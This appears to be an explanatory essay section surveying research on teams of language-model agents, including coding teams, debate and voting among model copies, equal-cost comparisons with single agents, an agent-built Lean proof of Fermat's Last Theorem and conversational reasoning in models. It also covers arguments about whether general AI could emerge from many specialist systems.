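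Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do other useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. GPT-6 Astra has already done well on one test of this kind, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules a player has to work out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7 per cent with the standard version, and that it used about half as many actions per level as people did. The test's organisers say that such closed puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

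Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists when resources are limited. Training a model on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the same weights, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, owed its success to a design and training aimed at that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

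They allow for an exception if the general system develops specialised parts inside itself, as mixture-of-experts models can. A general model may also be able to make specialised tools. According to Anthropic's account, reported by Hindustan Times, Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable, found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that carry some gene therapies, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted. If this becomes common, specialised methods could remain the best for many problems without people having to develop each one.

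The dispute over the word also has little to do with when human-level AI will arrive. In January 2026, Fortune reported that Hassabis, who believes in general intelligence, thought the systems of the time were "nowhere near" reaching it at a human level. LeCun, who doesn't believe in it, agreed with him that large language models were not the way to reach human-level intelligence.

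## Teams of language-model agents

Goldfeder and colleagues want separate AI systems for very different tasks. Separate systems can also cooperate, and since 2023 researchers and companies have built many teams of language-model agents that divide a job among themselves. Papers about these teams often cite Minsky.

### How a team does a job

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built a simple team and tested it on ProgramBench, a set of 200 programming tasks. In each task, an agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which processes video.

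One agent, the lead, receives the whole task. It starts a worker by writing an instruction, such as to find out how the program responds to a missing file. The worker sees this instruction but not the full task or the other workers' conversations. It runs commands in the team's shared workspace and sends the lead a report when it finishes. The lead can then start a new worker or give another job to the same one, which still has its earlier conversation. Finally, the lead combines the results, tests the new program and fixes what doesn't work.

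Small design choices affected the results. When the lead agent could keep working while it waited for its workers, the team finished sooner, but the lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers were done. This lowered scores by about six points until the researchers told the lead to collect every report first. Letting agents message one another did not raise scores. In the teams with the strongest model, 84 per cent of messages went to the lead, and workers rarely wrote to each other.

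Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The workers were most useful before anyone wrote code. A lead agent that used them only to study the original program and to help plan, then wrote the code itself, scored as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Adding programmers beyond four workers did not help further, because they spread the code over more files that the lead had to fit together. But on another benchmark, which supplies an outline of the program, the workers helped most by writing code.

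Companies run larger teams than these. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm can divide a task among as many as 300 sub-agents.

### Copies of one general model

In *A Concurrent Modular Agent*, Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) call their system a practical realisation of Minsky's theory. They used it to run Plantbot, a wheeled robot that carries a living plant. None of its modules directs the others. Some describe camera images, sounds and the condition of the soil, and write sentences such as "The soil is dry" into a shared store. Others read the store and decide whether to move, talk to visitors or clear out old memories.

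This closely resembles a society of mind, but all the language modules run on the same general model, GPT-4o mini. The soil module is a specialist only because of its instructions and its connection to a sensor. With different instructions, the same model could talk to the visitors, whereas Minsky's Builder can only turn other agents on and off.

Minsky needed K-lines partly because simple agents could not understand one another's messages. Plantbot's modules avoid this problem because they communicate in ordinary sentences, which their shared model had learned to understand before anyone built the robot.

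### Early societies and debates

Some early teams had more varied members. Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, connected up to 129 models that communicated in ordinary language. In some of these societies, text-only language models sent questions about a picture to models that could process images, then used the answers to describe it. These societies were closer to Minsky's theory than teams of copies are, although each member was already a large trained network.

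Debate among copies of a model became a popular alternative. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) compares a debate method named "Society of Mind" with other methods, using a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. In the majority vote, the copies never communicate.

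| Questions | One copy | Majority vote | Debate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 42.0 | 59.2 | 72.0 |
| School mathematics | 38.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| Common sense | 60.4 | 68.7 | 64.4 |

Debate helped considerably in arithmetic. In school mathematics, debate scored 24.5 points higher than a single copy of the model, but voting without debate produced 22 of those points. On common-sense questions, voting did better than debate. From an early comparison of debate with a single agent, readers would have credited the discussion with gains that came mostly from asking the model several times.

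Voting among copies of a model helps less when the copies make the same mistakes. If three copies are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, however many copies vote. Ferreira (2026) found in *Cognitive Cells* that extra copies of small models helped only when their errors were not too closely correlated. Debate, a shared blackboard and a chain of revisions did not beat voting with the same resources. Communication did help when the evidence was too long for any one copy's memory and the copies had to pass facts to one another.

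In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) ran discussions among copies of Llama 3 playing different characters. Adding participants could raise scores, but longer discussions lowered them. Small models gained much more than large ones, which suggests that some of the benefit came from making up for weaknesses that better models don't have.

### Which tasks suit a team

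Quiz questions are a poor test of teamwork because most real jobs involve many steps and new information along the way. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of longer task. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

They tried four team designs. In an independent team, the workers never communicate, and a final step joins their answers. A centralised team has a lead, and a decentralised team debates without one. A hybrid team has a lead but also lets workers exchange messages. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 30 to 45 per cent would count as 50 per cent.

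| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | Decentralised | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | Decentralised | +6% | −11% |
| Using a command line | 34.4% | Independent | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | Hybrid | −39% | −70% |

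The financial tasks were easy to split. To assess a merger, one worker could read the news and regulations, another could search company filings, and a third could examine the effect on operations. The lead then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these jobs one at a time and covered them less thoroughly.

In the planning tasks, an agent had to make objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six pieces of diorite in a grid and made the wall. Each of these three steps depended on the one before. A centralised team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the materials, which everyone could already see, and a third to make the wall. The team used much of its allowance on messages about the job.

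Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to lower the score once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the best team still did slightly better in office work, where single agents were well above it. The statistical model behind the threshold explains just over a third of the variation in scores when tested on new cases, although it correctly predicted the best design 87 per cent of the time. A journal version of the study was published in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

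Some of the differences are also less certain than they appear in the table. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each. The worst planning result came from independent teams, whose final step did not compare the workers' answers. But every team design did much worse than a single agent at planning, so a poor final step can't be the whole explanation.

### Comparisons at the same cost

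A team may do better than a single agent simply because it uses more computing. According to *Avalon-M1*, Anthropic credits most of the advantage of its own team of research agents to the extra tokens they use. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites an estimate that teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps, but they estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. Extra computing could therefore explain part of the large gain in financial analysis.

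In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and teams of agents the same number of tokens for thinking. They tested five kinds of team with four models on questions that required several facts in a row, such as a book's author, then the author's home town, then the town's founding year. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent did best or was statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39 per cent, against 38 for a team that debated. At the smallest budget, 100 tokens, debate led by 37 to 29, but that is too few tokens for useful reasoning.

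They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much information one thing provides about another. A message can leave out something relevant in C, but it can't add information about the answer that C did not contain. If a worker reports only the author's name, and two authors share it, the next worker may investigate the wrong one.

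The inequality describes what an ideal reader could do with C. Real models often overlook things in long texts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team with good summaries could then do better. The result also doesn't apply when workers find new information, because their messages no longer depend on C alone. The workers in the financial tasks searched sources that the lead had not read, and those on ProgramBench ran experiments that it had not tried. This is probably one reason teams did well at both.

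*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, a worker and a critic. All ran on the same model, which had seven billion weights. An automatic search improved the instructions for both sides, using the same total number of model calls for each. On 134 household tasks in a simulated home, the team succeeded 103 times and the single agent 101 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the final test, the team used 32 calls per task and the single agent used 18. The search had left the planner's and the critic's special instructions empty, so almost all the benefit came from better instructions for the worker. A model this small may be unable to play distinct roles, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

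DeepSeek trained a newer model for teamwork, with rewards for good results, for delegating and communicating, and for finishing quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares teams and single agents under the same deadline. On ProgramBench, the best team led the best single agent by 13.6 to 12.8 per cent after one hour and by 30.0 to 20.4 per cent after eight. These figures are preliminary, and equal time does not mean equal computing. But when time is limited, a team that can use more computers at once has an advantage.

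The size of that advantage depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If this share is s, a team of n agents needs at least

s + (1 − s)/n

of the time one agent would take. With eight agents, a job that is one-tenth sequential takes 21 per cent of the time, while one that is four-fifths sequential takes 82.5 per cent. Messages make both figures worse. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in building web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, the cost of coordination outweighed the savings.

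### A very long proof

One project in 2026 divided its work among agents on a much larger scale. The agents formalised a known proof by translating it into code for the proof checker Lean.

Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform for the project, reports that it took 11 days, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. A contributor to a discussion in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) had thought that AI would be better suited to a different proof, which classifies the building blocks of finite symmetries. The contributor wrote that this proof was too long for people to have any hope of formalising it, but that its arguments were more elementary than those for Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed a lot of mathematical machinery.

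The platform for Fermat's Last Theorem arranged the mathematics as a tree of statements. Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. Once the team has written down all three statements, one agent can prove A by assuming B and C, while two others prove B and C. No agent needs to know how the others' proofs work. Lean checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so they can't become part of the larger proof. As with the watchmaker Hora's method in Simon's story, a failed attempt wastes only one piece of the work.

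This project is strong evidence that a job with tens of thousands of parts need not take long. But it had two advantages that most jobs lack. Mathematicians had already found the proof, so the agents had a detailed plan, and Lean could check each piece automatically. No existing program can check part of a marketing campaign or a hospital's staffing plan in the same way. Even in mathematics, Lean can't determine whether a definition means what mathematicians intended, so people have to check the most important ones.

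### Debate within one model

A model might also hold something like a debate with itself. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long train of thought before they answer. Developers encourage this in training by rewarding correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this text often resembles a conversation among people with different views, and that this partly explains the models' success.

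The researchers collected language models' answers to 8,262 problems and had another model look for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and disagreements. After adjusting for length, the share of texts containing questions followed by answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without R1's reasoning training. The share containing changes of perspective was 21 points higher. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a chemistry problem, the judging model identified five distinct voices, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions.

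These comparisons show that the conversational style and the better reasoning occur together, but one need not cause the other. To test this, Kim, Lai and colleagues changed the internal activity of a smaller model, using a tool that separates the activity into thousands of "features", each of which responds to a certain kind of text. One feature is active for expressions of surprise in conversations, such as "Oh!". The researchers altered its strength while the model did arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 (one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). The model normally solved 27.1 per cent of the puzzles. Strengthening the feature raised this to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

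The experiment is good evidence that this feature affects reasoning, but weaker evidence for a society. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved the score by only about four points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind, so most of the 27.7-point gain must come from something particular to the surprise feature. The model also checked its results nearly six more times per puzzle, but a person working alone might also say "oh, wait" and look for a mistake, without any second voice. A statistical analysis in the paper attributes much of the gain to a direct effect of the feature, but "direct" means only that four measured habits, including checking, did not account for that part of it.

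A training experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. Before rewarding small models for right answers, the researchers trained some on dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems, all with correct solutions. With one model, the dialogue group solved about 38 per cent of puzzles after 40 steps of training, against 28 per cent for the monologue group. With another, the scores after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. But the dialogues may also have contained more checking and more changes of approach. A fairer test would use monologues with as much of both as the dialogues.

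A version of the first model that had seen neither dialogues nor monologues also caught up eventually. It asked questions and disagreed with itself more often as training went on, although it was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting. This fits the idea that conversation helps, but it also shows that the model didn't need example conversations to learn from. If these really are societies, a single set of weights produces all their members, and ordinary training is enough to make them appear.

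### General capability from many systems

Some writers expect general capability to come from a collection of systems rather than a single one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a future with AI services for every kind of task, including developing new services. If someone needed a system to translate a rare language, one service might collect the texts, another might train a model on them, and a third might test it. The collection could learn to do almost anything, even though no one system in it had every skill or pursued long-term goals of its own.

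Drexler distinguished learning a skill from using it. Separate systems can do the two, although a person does both with one brain and it is natural to imagine a general machine that does the same. A company, for example, can research a new product in one department and make it in another. Similarly, an AI service that writes contracts doesn't have to be able to learn chemistry, provided that other services can produce one that knows chemistry.

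On this view, general AI could have many parts without being far off, because automated developers would do much of the work on each part. In the earlier example, one team builds 100 parts in a row at ten years each, which takes 1,000 years. If every finished part sped up the work, so that each part took 5 per cent less time than the one before, all 100 would take about 199 years, and 1,000 parts would take only about a year longer. The 5 per cent is invented, and many services would not speed up AI research at all. For example, a program that recognises birdsong is unlikely to help anyone build one that writes contracts.

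Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar idea to language-model agents in their "patchwork" AGI hypothesis. They point out that the most capable models are too expensive to use for every task, so companies have a reason to build cheaper specialists. Shared standards for messages and tools make these specialists easier to connect, and the connected group might become generally intelligent before any of its members does.

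General machine intelligence could require many specialist agents and still not be far off, partly because different companies can build them at the same time. Each agent is worth selling long before the collection is complete, so a firm that makes one for reading company accounts doesn't have to wait for another firm to finish one for designing bridges.

### Objections to the collective view

Getting agents to work together may be harder than building them. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs. Diyi Yang, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on the study, thinks social intelligence limits the agents more than coding skill does. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested models on mazes and found that some that did well alone did much worse with a partner.

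If coordination is the main obstacle, nobody can use the progress of separate specialists to predict when general AI will arrive. But these coordination failures may not last. Developers had trained most of the models to work alone, and DeepSeek's results suggest that training for teamwork can help. A lead agent with authority over the others, as in Samway and colleagues' teams, also avoids some of the confusion between equal partners.

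In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that choose their own actions will outcompete those that only answer requests. An agent can act without waiting for a person and can decide what to learn, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. This could make it better even at tasks that seem to need no action. When predicting a disease from a scan, for example, it could request the most informative test.

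By this argument, a company might prefer one agent that learns from the outcome of a whole project to a chain of Drexler's services, each with information about only its own part. This is a strong objection to a collection of passive tools, but a weaker one to a team directed by a capable agent or one whose members train together, as DeepSeek's did. Such a team has many of the advantages Branwen attributes to agents, so whether to call it a collection or a single agent is partly a matter of definition.

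Experiments with today's teams also provide little support for the claim that narrow systems can combine into a general one, because nearly all the experiments start with a general model. Even the cheap workers on ProgramBench can write prose, explain a law or discuss a poem. Samway and colleagues used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which from strongest to weakest are Sol, Terra and Luna. With Luna workers, replacing a Luna lead with Terra raised the score by 20.9 per cent, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4 per cent. A Terra lead with Luna workers still scored 10.3 per cent lower than Sol working alone.

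A defender of the patchwork hypothesis can reply that useful collections already include narrow systems. For example, a language model with access to Lean, a proof assistant, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, can do more than it could alone. But the language model chooses when to use these tools and interprets their results. If every useful collection needs a member that can do this, progress towards general AI depends more on improving that member than on adding specialists.
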